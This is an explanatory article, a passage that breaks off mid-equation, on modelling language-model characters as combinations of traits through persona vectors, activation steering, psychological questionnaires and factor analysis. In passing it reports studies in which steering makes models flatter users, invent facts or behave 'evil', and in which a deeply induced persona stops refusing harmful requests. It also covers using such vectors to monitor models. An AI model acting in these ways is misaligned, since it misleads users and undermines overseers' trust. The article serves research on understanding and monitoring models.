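# Describing a language model's character as a combination of traits: methods, evidence and limits

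## What it means to describe a character as a combination of traits

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because a model learns to predict from a vast collection of human writing, it learns to continue the writing of many sorts of people, and a one-line instruction is often enough to make it answer as a pirate, a tax inspector or a ghost instead of the usual polite helper. One way to describe this variety is to treat every character as a combination of the same traits in different amounts. A kind teacher and a kind thief would then share kindness and differ in other traits. If that is right, a fairly short list of traits could describe a very long list of characters, and a developer could measure or change one trait without studying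 each character afresh.

The characters come from the first phase of training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a story about two colleagues who secretly want the same job, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants. Developers then train the model further on dialogues between a user and one character, the Assistant, and reinforce its helpful and accurate answers. The Assistant becomes the default, but the other characters remain available. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, also argue that a model uses the same internal representations for the Assistant as for the people in its training text. For example, when researchers inject a pattern of activity that accompanies sarcastic people in that text, the Assistant becomes sarcastic. This is some reason to expect that the Assistant and the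 other characters are made up of the same components. Research papers usually call a character a "persona". A trait is a disposition that characters can have to different degrees, such as warmth or carelessness.

### Activations, directions and steering

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each of the model's layers updates in turn, partly with information from earlier tokens. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 4,096 of them per token at each layer. The model converts the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout a conversation, so when an instruction makes the Assistant act as a tax inspector, the difference must be in the activations.

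Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture the larger space, but its geometry works the same way. Suppose warmth runs to the right on the sheet and rigour runs upwards. A researcher averages a model's activations while it writes as a tutor, and the average lands at (4, 3), which means four units of warmth and three of rigour. The average for an auditor might be (0, 5), which is neither warm nor cold, and very rigorous. Such an average is called a role vector. A perpendicular from the tutor's point to the warmth line meets it at 4, which is the tutor's warmth.

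In real activations, usually no single number among the 4,096 stands for warmth. The warmth direction, if there is one, involves many of these numbers. Researchers look for it by comparing activations while the model shows the trait with activations while it does not. The result is a trait vector, which many papers call a "persona vector". Researchers also choose the zero point. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) built role vectors from 275 roles and subtracted their average before looking for structure, so that zero stands for an average character. Without that step, whatever all characters have in common could hide the differences between them.

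Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree. Multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The tutor and the auditor both have length 5, so their similarity is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. The tutor's similarity to the warmth direction is 0.8. The auditor's is 0, the value for perpendicular directions, and opposite directions give −1. Length doesn't affect similarity, so a character at (8, 6) has a similarity of 1 to the tutor although it is twice as warm and twice as rigorous. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. A similarity near 0 between warmth and rigour is therefore weak evidence that a model treats them as separate traits.

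Steering changes the activations on purpose. While the model writes, a researcher adds a multiple of a trait vector at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the trait vector and α is the steering coefficient. If v is one unit of warmth and α is 4, the auditor moves from (0, 5) to (4, 5). Subtracting two units of rigour then moves it to (4, 3), the tutor's position. If a character is a combination of traits, the model should now write like the tutor.

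Steering tests cause and effect by adding a trait's vector and checking how the model's text changes. This test is harder to pass by accident than a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, because a probe can succeed on any pattern that happens to accompany the trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that an "evil" vector made a model talk about unethical acts, a sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and a hallucination vector made it invent facts.

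When there are thousands of responses, another language model, called an LLM judge, usually decides whether the text became warmer. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini rates each response's altruism from 0 to 100, and the vector includes a pair of responses only if the altruistic one scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. This costs little, but it defines altruism as whatever the judge rates as altruistic. If the same judge also scores the steered text, its mistakes affect both the vector and its evaluation, and readers can't detect them from the scores.

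### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists described people as combinations of traits before anyone described language models that way. Early in the twentieth century, some psychologists began to assume that the differences between people that matter most become part of the vocabulary, and that the most important ones become single words. On this assumption, a dictionary contains a list of candidate traits, but many of them overlap. For example, people who score high on "organised" also tend to score high on "thorough". Psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few scales behind many correlated ratings, to reduce the list to the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Scores on these five traits roughly describe a person's character, and scores on narrower facets of each trait add detail.

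Psychologists disagree about whether a trait causes behaviour or only summarises it. The Big Five are useful either way, but steering a language model depends on traits being causes, because adding a trait vector has to produce the behaviour.

The other source is a finding about word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The network seemed to have stored gender as a direction, the same one for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman". This pattern may not be general, since Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies in its original test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

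Research on modern language models revived the idea as the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. According to Chris Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), features that are present together appear as the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. In the same way, a warm, rigorous character would be the sum of a warmth vector and a rigour vector, and a warmer character would have a longer warmth vector.

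Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and others represent numbers along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and evidence for one feature, model or layer is of little use for predicting another. Results also depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes that looked for black and white discs were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes that looked for "my" discs and "your" discs reached 99%. Warmth could be a poor choice of feature in the same way, if a model cleanly represents something close to it instead.

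### The rival view

Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, argued against the additive theory, which he wrote as the formula impression = a + b and so on, with one term per trait. He gave people lists of someone's traits and found that changing "warm" to "cold" changed their impression of the whole person. He argued that people look for a single character who could have all the listed traits, and that some traits determine what the others mean. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example that "intelligent" sounds better next to "warm" than next to "cold". The replication record in FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality* is mixed, and it includes a 2014 attempt that found no evidence for a primacy of warmth. But Asch's theory requires only that traits change one another's meaning, not that warmth be special.

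On this theory, a language model learns whole characters from text, so a nurse's warmth and a salesman's warmth would be two different things that share an English name. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives a toy case that shows how hard this would be to notice. A network has one unit for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or blue square, but no unit for red. A probe for red still works perfectly, because it only has to add up the units for red things. In the same way, a warmth probe could score well on a model that represents a warm nurse and a warm salesman but has no separate representation of warmth.

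The best recent evidence on this side comes from a study of political characters. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured where 9,493 common words fell along 33 axes such as good–bad and soft–hard. With no instruction, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). Words closer to the liberal end tended to be closer to the good end under the liberal character (a correlation of 0.75), as did words closer to the conservative end under the conservative character (0.79). They then trained probes for moral acceptability on uncontroversial statements, with no character, and applied the same probes under each character. For actions that conservatives typically endorse, the median probability of being "acceptable"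 was 3 to 21% under the liberal character and 67 to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

A result like that may mean that the direction has lost its meaning, or that it always meant "acceptable to whoever is speaking". On the second reading, it represents the same thing in every character, as a shared direction should. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, lean towards the second reading of similar findings. They cite a direction that tracks which tasks the Assistant prefers. When the model plays an evil character, the same direction is active for writing phishing emails.

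The angles between axes also changed, which is harder to explain on the second reading. For the conservative character, "hard" leans towards "good" (cosine similarity 0.29), while for the liberal one the two are unrelated. The differences between the two characters' geometry correlated at 0.69 with differences in how much steering the model along one axis also moved it along others. However, Kozlowski and colleagues stress that the two spaces stay very similar overall, and kind–cruel stays close to good–bad under either character. The most natural conclusion is that characters share a common frame but alter it, by a lot for contested concepts like "conservative" and probably by less for something like warmth.

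### Four claims that can fail separately

"Characters are compositional" is really four claims.

1. Shared coordinates: different characters can go in one space with the same axes. The tutor and the auditor belong on one sheet of paper.
2. Additivity: the effect of two traits together is the sum of their separate effects.
3. Reuse: a trait vector keeps its meaning in other characters, prompts and models. Warmth taken from the tutor also warms the auditor.
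4. Completeness: the listed traits account for the whole character, with little left over.

The four claims are not fully independent, since without shared axes there is little to reuse. But each of the last three can fail while the first holds, and people often treat a good result on one as support for all four.

The standard methods return axes for any set of vectors, even random ones, so finding axes does not show that characters share coordinates. It would count against shared coordinates if the warmth directions from two groups of characters were no more similar than chance would predict, or if axes from half the characters described the other half badly. Beckmann and Butlin consider an intermediate case, in which all characters share a space but the model tends to settle into a few stable regions of it, with the Assistant and a generally malicious character as the best candidates. The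 space would then contain a point halfway between tutor and auditor, but the model could not hold that character for long.

A test of additivity compares the judge scores under combined steering with the scores predicted by adding each vector's separate effects. Suppose the unsteered model scores 40 for warmth and 50 for rigour. Steering with warmth alone gives 70 and 45, and steering with rigour alone gives 30 and 80. The warmth vector therefore lowers rigour by 5 points, and the rigour vector lowers warmth by 10. These side effects are consistent with additivity if they also add up. The prediction for both vectors at once is 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 for warmth and 50 − 5 + 30 = 75 for rigour. A measured warmth of 45 would be evidence against additivity, and the missing 15 points are called interference. Scores near 0 or 100 are unsuitable for this test because the end of the scale can cut off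 part of the effect. *PERSONA* (2026) makes the strong claim that side effects "compose linearly during vector addition", after a test that combined an "inventive" vector with a "nervous" one and tracked carelessness as the side effect.

A simple sum of traits may not be enough to describe some characters. Adding up warmth, strictness, patients and staff gives the same total for a head nurse who is warm to patients and strict with staff as for one who is strict with patients and warm to staff. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the general problem that feature vectors, despite their success, give an incomplete picture without an account of how networks combine them into relationships.

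Reuse fails if adding the tutor's warmth vector to the auditor has no effect, or makes the auditor a flatterer. It can also fail within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones, then replayed a conversation in which an AI talks about being conscious. The direction still worked on ordinary science questions, but on questions about the model's own consciousness it now sorted true and false answers the wrong way round. They also found that steering along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They did not study personality traits, but there is no obvious reason why a warmth vector would be immune to these changes.

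Whether a list of traits describes a character completely depends on the remainder, which is what is left of the character's vector after subtracting its trait components. If the tutor has a third, unnamed coordinate and its full position is (4, 3, 12), its length is 13, and warmth and rigour together account for 25 of the 169 units of squared length, about 15%. Whether that is a failure depends on what the third coordinate represents. Lu and colleagues found that the main axes separating their characters explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. They suggest that much of the rest is the content and syntax of the response, which a theory of character doesn't have to explain. The remainder would count against the description if it changed how the character behaves, or if a judge no longer recognised the character when researchers rebuilt it from its listed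 traits alone.

Nobody knows how many traits the list would need. Africa and Irving (2026), in *Thousand-dimensional structure*, hope for something like 1,000 dimensions, and they worry that training a model towards the right point in those would push bad behaviour into another 1,000 that nobody is monitoring. A short list could easily mislead. Beckmann and Butlin report that an Assistant role-playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, while a model in which researchers have induced Voldemort more deeply does not. The two might well get the same scores for coldness and menace.

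## Choosing the list of traits

A method that measures only warmth and rigour will describe every character in those terms. Two characters that differ only in a trait missing from the list will look the same, so the choice of traits limits every later step. Some researchers take their list from human psychology, usually the Big Five, while others derive one from the models' behaviour.

### Importing the Big Five

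*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reason for borrowing a trait list from psychology, which is that the Big Five cover a wide range of personality with a short list. A hand-picked list such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination covers only a few undesirable behaviours. In *Persona Cartography* (2026), Baines and colleagues trained one adapter, a small removable set of weight changes, for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, ten in all, and found that the adapters combine roughly additively.

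In people, the evidence for the Big Five goes beyond factor analysis. Scores are fairly stable over the years, self-descriptions partly agree with descriptions by people who know the person, and the scores predict behaviour to some extent. But the number five is partly a convention. The rival HEXACO model has six factors, and an analysis of answers from 1.3 million people found two broader factors as well as the usual five. A trait score is also only an average. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) cites research showing that trait-related behaviour varies more within one person across situations than between people.

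None of this evidence is about language models, and a factor structure is specific to the population it came from. Extraversion and agreeableness are separate factors because plenty of people are high on one and low on the other. In a population without such people, the same questionnaire would yield a single factor for both traits.

Something like this seems to happen with chatbots. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits were so strongly correlated (at least 0.92) that they amounted to a single trait. Training raw models to be assistants is a likely cause, since it shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. If every developer trains for calm, friendly and diligent answers, those traits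 will rise together.

However, Zierahn and colleagues compared whole models, and a single model can play both a rude genius and a kind fool. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) examines the internal representations of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It built a direction for each trait separately from examples of contrasting behaviour, and the relations between these directions matched a structure derived from millions of human ratings. The two main axes were social and intellectual. This result is more relevant to describing many characters, and it supports using traits that describe people.

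But models may have learned the correlations people expect between traits, which are stronger than the real ones. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 people's answers to 20 Big Five items and had the models predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires on topics such as stress and coping. The predicted correlations between scales followed the human pattern but were stronger. The slope of predicted against human correlations was above 1 for every model tested. For Gemini 2.5 it was 1.42, so a correlation of 0.3 in people would become roughly 0.43 in the model's predictions. A character that a developer specifies with a few Big Five scores could therefore be more stereotyped than a real person with the same scores.

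Despite its title, this study does not show that a model's personality needs more than five dimensions, although *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) cites it for that claim. *PersonaManifold* offers better evidence itself, estimating that the activations of about 2,000 characters vary along 15 to 23 dimensions.

### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

Researchers who use the Big Five traits often use the Big Five questionnaires too, asking the model how far it agrees with statements about itself. Using the questionnaires is a separate decision, and the evidence against it is much stronger than the evidence against using the traits.

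In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then set them tasks adapted from psychology. One task, a card game, measured risk-taking. Another measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

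They then instructed the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness clearly distinguished the runs that had the instruction (regression coefficient 3.95), but sycophancy did not (0.03). The task may explain part of this gap, because an agreeable person need not give way on moral questions. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B did better than chance, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

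Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, used everyday requests instead of laboratory tasks. They started from 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. Earlier, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and filled in a personality questionnaire, which linked some replies to particular traits. Song and colleagues measured how probable each reply was for eight open models to estimate which traits each model tended to express. Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with the ranking from the replies were only 0.26 and 0.11 on average. These averages are rough because each ranking has only five entries and a reply can be probable for reasons unrelated to its trait.

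They attribute this to questionnaire items making it obvious what they measure. A statement about being talkative is clearly about extraversion, so a model can answer all the extraversion statements alike without tending to be extraverted. The trait an item belonged to explained 15% to 79% of the variation in questionnaire answers, depending on the model. It explained less than 4% of the variation in the probabilities of replies, about what random labels would give.

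The problem could still be the use of questionnaires written for humans, rather than self-description itself. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors: Responsiveness, Deference, Boldness, Guardedness and Verbosity. These were so consistent that the questionnaire would normally be considered a good one.

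Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing on the same five traits. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09. It was highest for Verbosity, at 0.40. For Guardedness it was −0.14, even though human raters and LLM judges agreed well about which models were guarded (0.63). People rated Llama 4 Maverick as much more guarded than average, while its own answers put it slightly below average.

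LLM judges don't fully solve the problems with questionnaires. On Responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. With 25 models this is suggestive at most, but the judges and the models could share the same idea of a good assistant. Researchers can use the Big Five traits without the questionnaires, as long as people check at least some of the scores that replace them.

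### Deriving a list with factor analysis

Baines and colleagues chose the Big Five partly for convenience, and expected the traits that matter most in a model to be different. To look for them, they had Llama 3.1 8B play the Assistant in 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each. The simulated user had one of 25 personality types and followed one of 100 scenarios. After each conversation, they gave the model a questionnaire of 72 items, each a forced choice between two options. The answers form a table with one row per conversation and one column per item.

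Factor analysis starts from the correlations between the columns. With 72 items there are 2,556 pairs, and the aim is to explain all of their correlations with a few hidden quantities, the factors. The model for each item is:

x = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + e

x is the answer to the item, and each F is a factor, which has one value per conversation. Each λ, called a loading, measures how strongly the item depends on that factor, and e is whatever affects this item alone. Two items correlate because they depend on the same factors. Suppose three items about taking the lead have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor. If the answers are on a standard scale, the predicted correlation of any two items is the product of their loadings, so the three pairs should correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. In practice, researchers start with the observed correlations and find the loadings that best reproduce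 them. Baines and colleagues used principal axis factoring, a version that models only the variation that items share.

The researcher has to decide how many factors to keep. In Contreras's data, a standard test that compares the factors with those found in random data gave 19, but most of these looked like by-products of the method. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and kept five because they were stable and easy to interpret.

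The next step is rotation, which chooses axes for the space that the factors define. Different sets of axes reproduce the correlations equally well, just as one can describe a position on a map with north and east or with north-east and south-east. The data therefore constrain the space more tightly than the particular traits. Baines and colleagues used oblimin rotation, which looks for axes on which each item loads strongly on few factors, and allows the factors to correlate. Finally, the researcher names each factor after reading the items with the highest loadings on it.

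Baines and colleagues named theirs Tone, Initiative, Didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and Epistemic Caution (a tendency to hedge). They checked reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items of one scale hang together. For k items with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The four factors had alphas between 0.72 and 0.87, which psychologists would usually accept. On a ten-item scale, that range corresponds to average correlations between items of about 0.2 to 0.4. Alpha rises with the number of items, so a long scale can score well even when its items have little in common. Contreras's factors all had alphas of at least 0.93 but did not predict behaviour.

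The factors replicated only partially when Baines and colleagues tried other models and when Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questionnaire. They also trained one adapter to raise Initiative, the factor that explained the most variation, and another to lower it. The first raised Initiative, but the second had a weaker and less specific effect, and both reduced Epistemic Caution. If the two traits were simply opposites, lowering Initiative should have raised Epistemic Caution, so the training procedure may have caused the drop. All ten Big Five adapters shifted their own trait in the intended direction, so a trait derived from a model is not necessarily easier to control than one taken from human psychology.

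Another weakness is that the factors came from the model's own answers to the 72 items, not from independent ratings of the conversations. The model did have a real conversation to refer to, which is better than asking about its personality in the abstract. Factor analysis can only group the items it receives, so a trait that none of the 72 items covered could not have appeared.

### Anthropic's four value axes

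*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger attempt that used real conversations instead of a questionnaire. It collected 3,307 values, such as transparency, that Claude stated or demonstrated in hundreds of thousands of conversations. In July 2026 a follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, reduced these to four axes.

The researchers first merged values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labelled each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, because frequent requests for condolence letters, for example, could otherwise make Claude look warm. Then they looked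 for values that tend to appear together. The resulting axes run from Deference to Caution, from Warmth to Rigor, from Depth to Brevity, and from Candor to Execution (a polished, confident answer).

Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, that is 15% of what remains after an earlier step, presumably the controls. If all 339 values varied equally and independently, four axes would capture about 1%, so the axes reflect real structure, but most of the variation lies outside them.

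The differences between models are small. Opus 4.7 is 0.24 standard deviations towards Caution and Sonnet 4.6 is 0.17 towards Warmth, so their conversations overlap heavily. Anthropic's staff and users had described the models in similar terms, which gives the axes some support, though a comparison with blind human ratings would be stronger evidence. Across languages, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian.

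Warmth and rigour are opposite ends of one axis here, whereas describing the imaginary tutor and auditor took two axes. Anthropic notes that Claude can express both in the same conversation, but in practice more of one tends to mean less of the other. Such an axis summarises what Claude usually does, but it doesn't show that the two traits are inseparable inside the model. A developer who wanted a warm, rigorous tutor would be wrong to assume that increasing one must reduce the other.

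### How to choose

| Study | Material | Source of the scores | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Cartography* | 2,500 simulated conversations with one model | The model's answers to 72 items | Tone, Initiative, Didacticism, Epistemic Caution |
| Contreras | 25 models, with no prior conversation | Each model's answers to 300 items | Responsiveness, Deference, Boldness, Guardedness, Verbosity |
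| Anthropic | 309,815 real conversations with three models | Claude's labels for 339 values | Deference–Caution, Warmth–Rigor, Depth–Brevity, Candor–Execution |

Judging by their trait names, the three derived lists partly overlap, since all include some form of caution and something close to how much the model explains. These traits describe how an assistant does its job, which the Big Five were not designed to measure. A developer who wants to track an assistant across versions should probably derive a list. Someone who wants to compare a teacher, a thief and a ghost has more reason to import one, because the derived lists mostly describe variation in the Assistant.

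Derived lists also tend to miss rare behaviour. Factor analysis picks out the traits that account for the most variation, and a disposition that appears in one conversation in 10,000 accounts for almost none. None of the three lists contains anything like neuroticism, yet Baines and colleagues found that moving a model along the neuroticism axis changed how frustrated it became. Adding dangerous traits such as deceitfulness by hand is safer than waiting for factor analysis to find them.

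The best list probably combines a broad existing set of traits with hand-picked ones that matter for the purpose. The researcher should define each trait by things a reader could see in a text, score a varied set of characters on all of them, and then run factor analysis on the scores to see which traits are redundant.

The scores of redundant traits rise and fall together. A correlation of 0.92, as in the study by Zierahn and colleagues, means that one trait's score predicts about 85% of the variation in the other, so the second adds little. Before merging the two, it is worth checking whether the sample caused the correlation. If every kind character in the set is also careful, the researcher can add some who are kind but careless. If the scores still move together, the judge may be confusing the traits, or the model may be unable to separate them.

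A list of traits can also leave some behaviour uncovered. Factor analysis tends to hide these gaps because researchers usually drop items that fit no factor. Contreras's five factors use only 100 of the 240 items. The other 140 also cover things that chatbots do, and a researcher should read them before deciding that five traits are enough. A more direct check is to find pairs of characters with nearly identical scores and ask people to tell them apart by their replies. If people can do this easily, the list is missing a trait, and the best place to look for it is in the replies people used to tell the characters apart.

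## Finding the direction for one trait

Each trait on the list needs a direction that represents it in the model's activations. Most recent work on characters finds this direction with a largely automatic procedure from Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, which needs only the trait's name and description. Several groups have repeated the procedure on other models. Finding a vector this way is much easier than showing that it represents the trait.

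### The standard procedure

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, ran the procedure for eight traits in Llama 3.2 3B. For empathy, the steps were:

1. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation. One prompt asked for compassion and active listening, and its partner asked for detachment and a focus on facts.
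2. Haiku also wrote 40 questions that give empathy a chance to show, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
3. Llama answered every question under each of the ten prompts, which produced 400 responses.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scored the empathy of each response from 0 to 100. The researchers kept responses to the empathetic prompts that scored above 50, and responses to the detached prompts that scored below 50.
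5. They averaged Llama's activations over the tokens of each response, so that each response became one list of numbers per layer.
6. They averaged these lists over the empathetic responses and over the detached ones, and subtracted the second average from the first.

The result is the trait vector, and researchers call the calculation the difference of means:

v = (1/n₊) Σ₊ h(x) − (1/n₋) Σ₋ h(x)

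Here h(x) is the list of averaged activations for response x. The first sum runs over the n₊ responses that show the trait, and the second over the n₋ responses that don't.

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. On the imaginary sheet of paper, suppose warm responses average (6, 3) and cold ones average (2, 3). The difference is (4, 0), because both groups are equally rigorous. But anything that varies along with the trait remains in the difference. If the warm responses are also longer, and length is a third coordinate, the averages might be (6, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 2). The difference is then (4, 0, 3), and steering with it makes responses both warmer and longer. Using many prompts and questions cancels the quirks of any one of them, but if warm responses are always longer, more data won't remove length from the direction.

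The filter in step 4 matters because models don't always follow the system prompt, and a detached reply in the empathetic group would pull the two averages closer together. Some researchers also drop incoherent text. *Persona Matters* (2026), for example, keeps a response only if the judge gives it at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. If a model refuses to write any examples of a trait, the method yields no vector for that trait.

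Averaging over the response keeps the instruction's words out of the average. A vector taken from finished text can also change what the model writes next. Anthropic's researchers suspect this happens because a character persists over many tokens, so a model that has just shown a trait will probably keep showing it.

### Choosing a layer and a coefficient

The procedure gives one vector per layer, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a steering coefficient. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested five layers with coefficients from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3 8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A full sweep for one trait took up to about 13 hours on one graphics processor.

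A larger coefficient usually strengthens the trait until the text becomes incoherent, so the sweep needs a quality threshold. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) selects the layer with the highest trait score among those with coherence of at least 50. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, scanned the layers coarsely, then tested the coefficient in finer steps at the best layer. They discarded any setting at which the model completed fewer than 80% of its tasks.

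Coefficients from different papers are often not comparable. Zeng and colleagues multiply the raw trait vector, whose length depends on the trait and the layer. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use a version that corrects for this:

h′ = h + c · μ · v/|v|

Here μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so in any model a coefficient c of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth of that length.

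### What the vectors can do

Anthropic tested the procedure on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. It used the vectors for monitoring as well as steering. It wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, paired them with questions, and measured how strongly the model's activations pointed along the trait vector before the model began to answer. The activations pointed more strongly along the evil vector when an evil answer followed, and the same was true for the other two traits. A developer could use this measurement as a warning before the model has written anything. The vectors also helped to predict how further training would change a model's character.

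In a later study, Zeng and colleagues steered with vectors for general traits such as humor, anger and optimism. At the highest coefficient, the judge's score for the trait rose by an average of 21 points out of 100 in Qwen3 8B and 11 in gpt-oss-20b. These averages include layers where the vectors worked badly, and traits that had little room to rise because the model already showed them strongly.

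To test the trait vectors for monitoring, Karny and colleagues had Haiku write 25 system prompts per trait that each asked for the trait at a level from 1 to 5. They measured how far the activations at the end of each prompt lay along the trait vector. The requested level explained 73 to 90% of the variation in this measure for five of the eight traits, including empathy and toxicity. It explained 56 to 57% for encouragement and sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination.

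These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the layer that gave the best results on the same prompts. They also compared the vector with what the prompt asked for, which may differ from what the chatbot did. Shorter prompts gave larger values than longer ones with the same meaning, so the measure depends partly on prompt length.

### Reading a trait and causing it

A direction that is good for monitoring a trait can be poor for steering it, as *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* illustrates. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explain every answer. They then put these explanations into prompts, had the model answer ten unrelated questions in a manner that matched them, and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they used linear regression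 to find the direction that best predicted the character's score.

When used as probes on a different set of adjectives, the directions cleanly separated words associated with a high score on a trait from those associated with a low score.

To test steering, Frising and Balcells asked the model to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Steering with one version of the extraversion vector moved its choices steadily from one set to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any coefficient they tried. Steering changed the model's open-ended writing very little, and coefficients beyond 0.4 in either direction produced gibberish.

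The study may overstate the gap. Frising and Balcells read samples of the open-ended answers but did not score them. They also added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, rather than throughout the response as is standard, and the effect of adding it once could wear off in a long answer. Still, there is a general reason to expect a gap.

Suppose one of the model's numbers, A, is the warmth of the reply plus the emotional tone of the topic, and another, B, is the tone of the topic alone. The best probe for warmth computes A − B, which removes the effect of the topic. Warm and cold replies to the same questions differ only in A, so the difference of means points along A. The probe's direction is (1, −1) and the difference of means is (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0.71. Steering along the probe's direction would also have the unintended effect of lowering B.

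*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes the same geometry in real models. Variation within each group tilts the best probe away from the line that joins the two averages. The study tested a continuous range of directions between that probe and that line and found that, for equal side effects, the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for steering it.

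A probe may also rely on activation values that later layers hardly use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted its probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. Steering improved substantially, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Most of the ordinary probes' weakness in steering therefore came from parts of the direction that added little to their accuracy.

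A wide gap between the two groups of activations does not guarantee good steering either, so the only way to find out whether a vector works is to steer the model with it. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the gap explained 0.2% of the variation in steering performance. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds that when a model represents a concept non-linearly, a flexible classifier can detect the concept but the difference of means fails to steer it.

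### A vector that works may not be the trait

A steering test can succeed without showing what the vector represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) that many different vectors produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour which of them the model itself uses.

Their argument starts from the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. For a small push, the change in these scores is roughly:

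change in scores ≈ αJv

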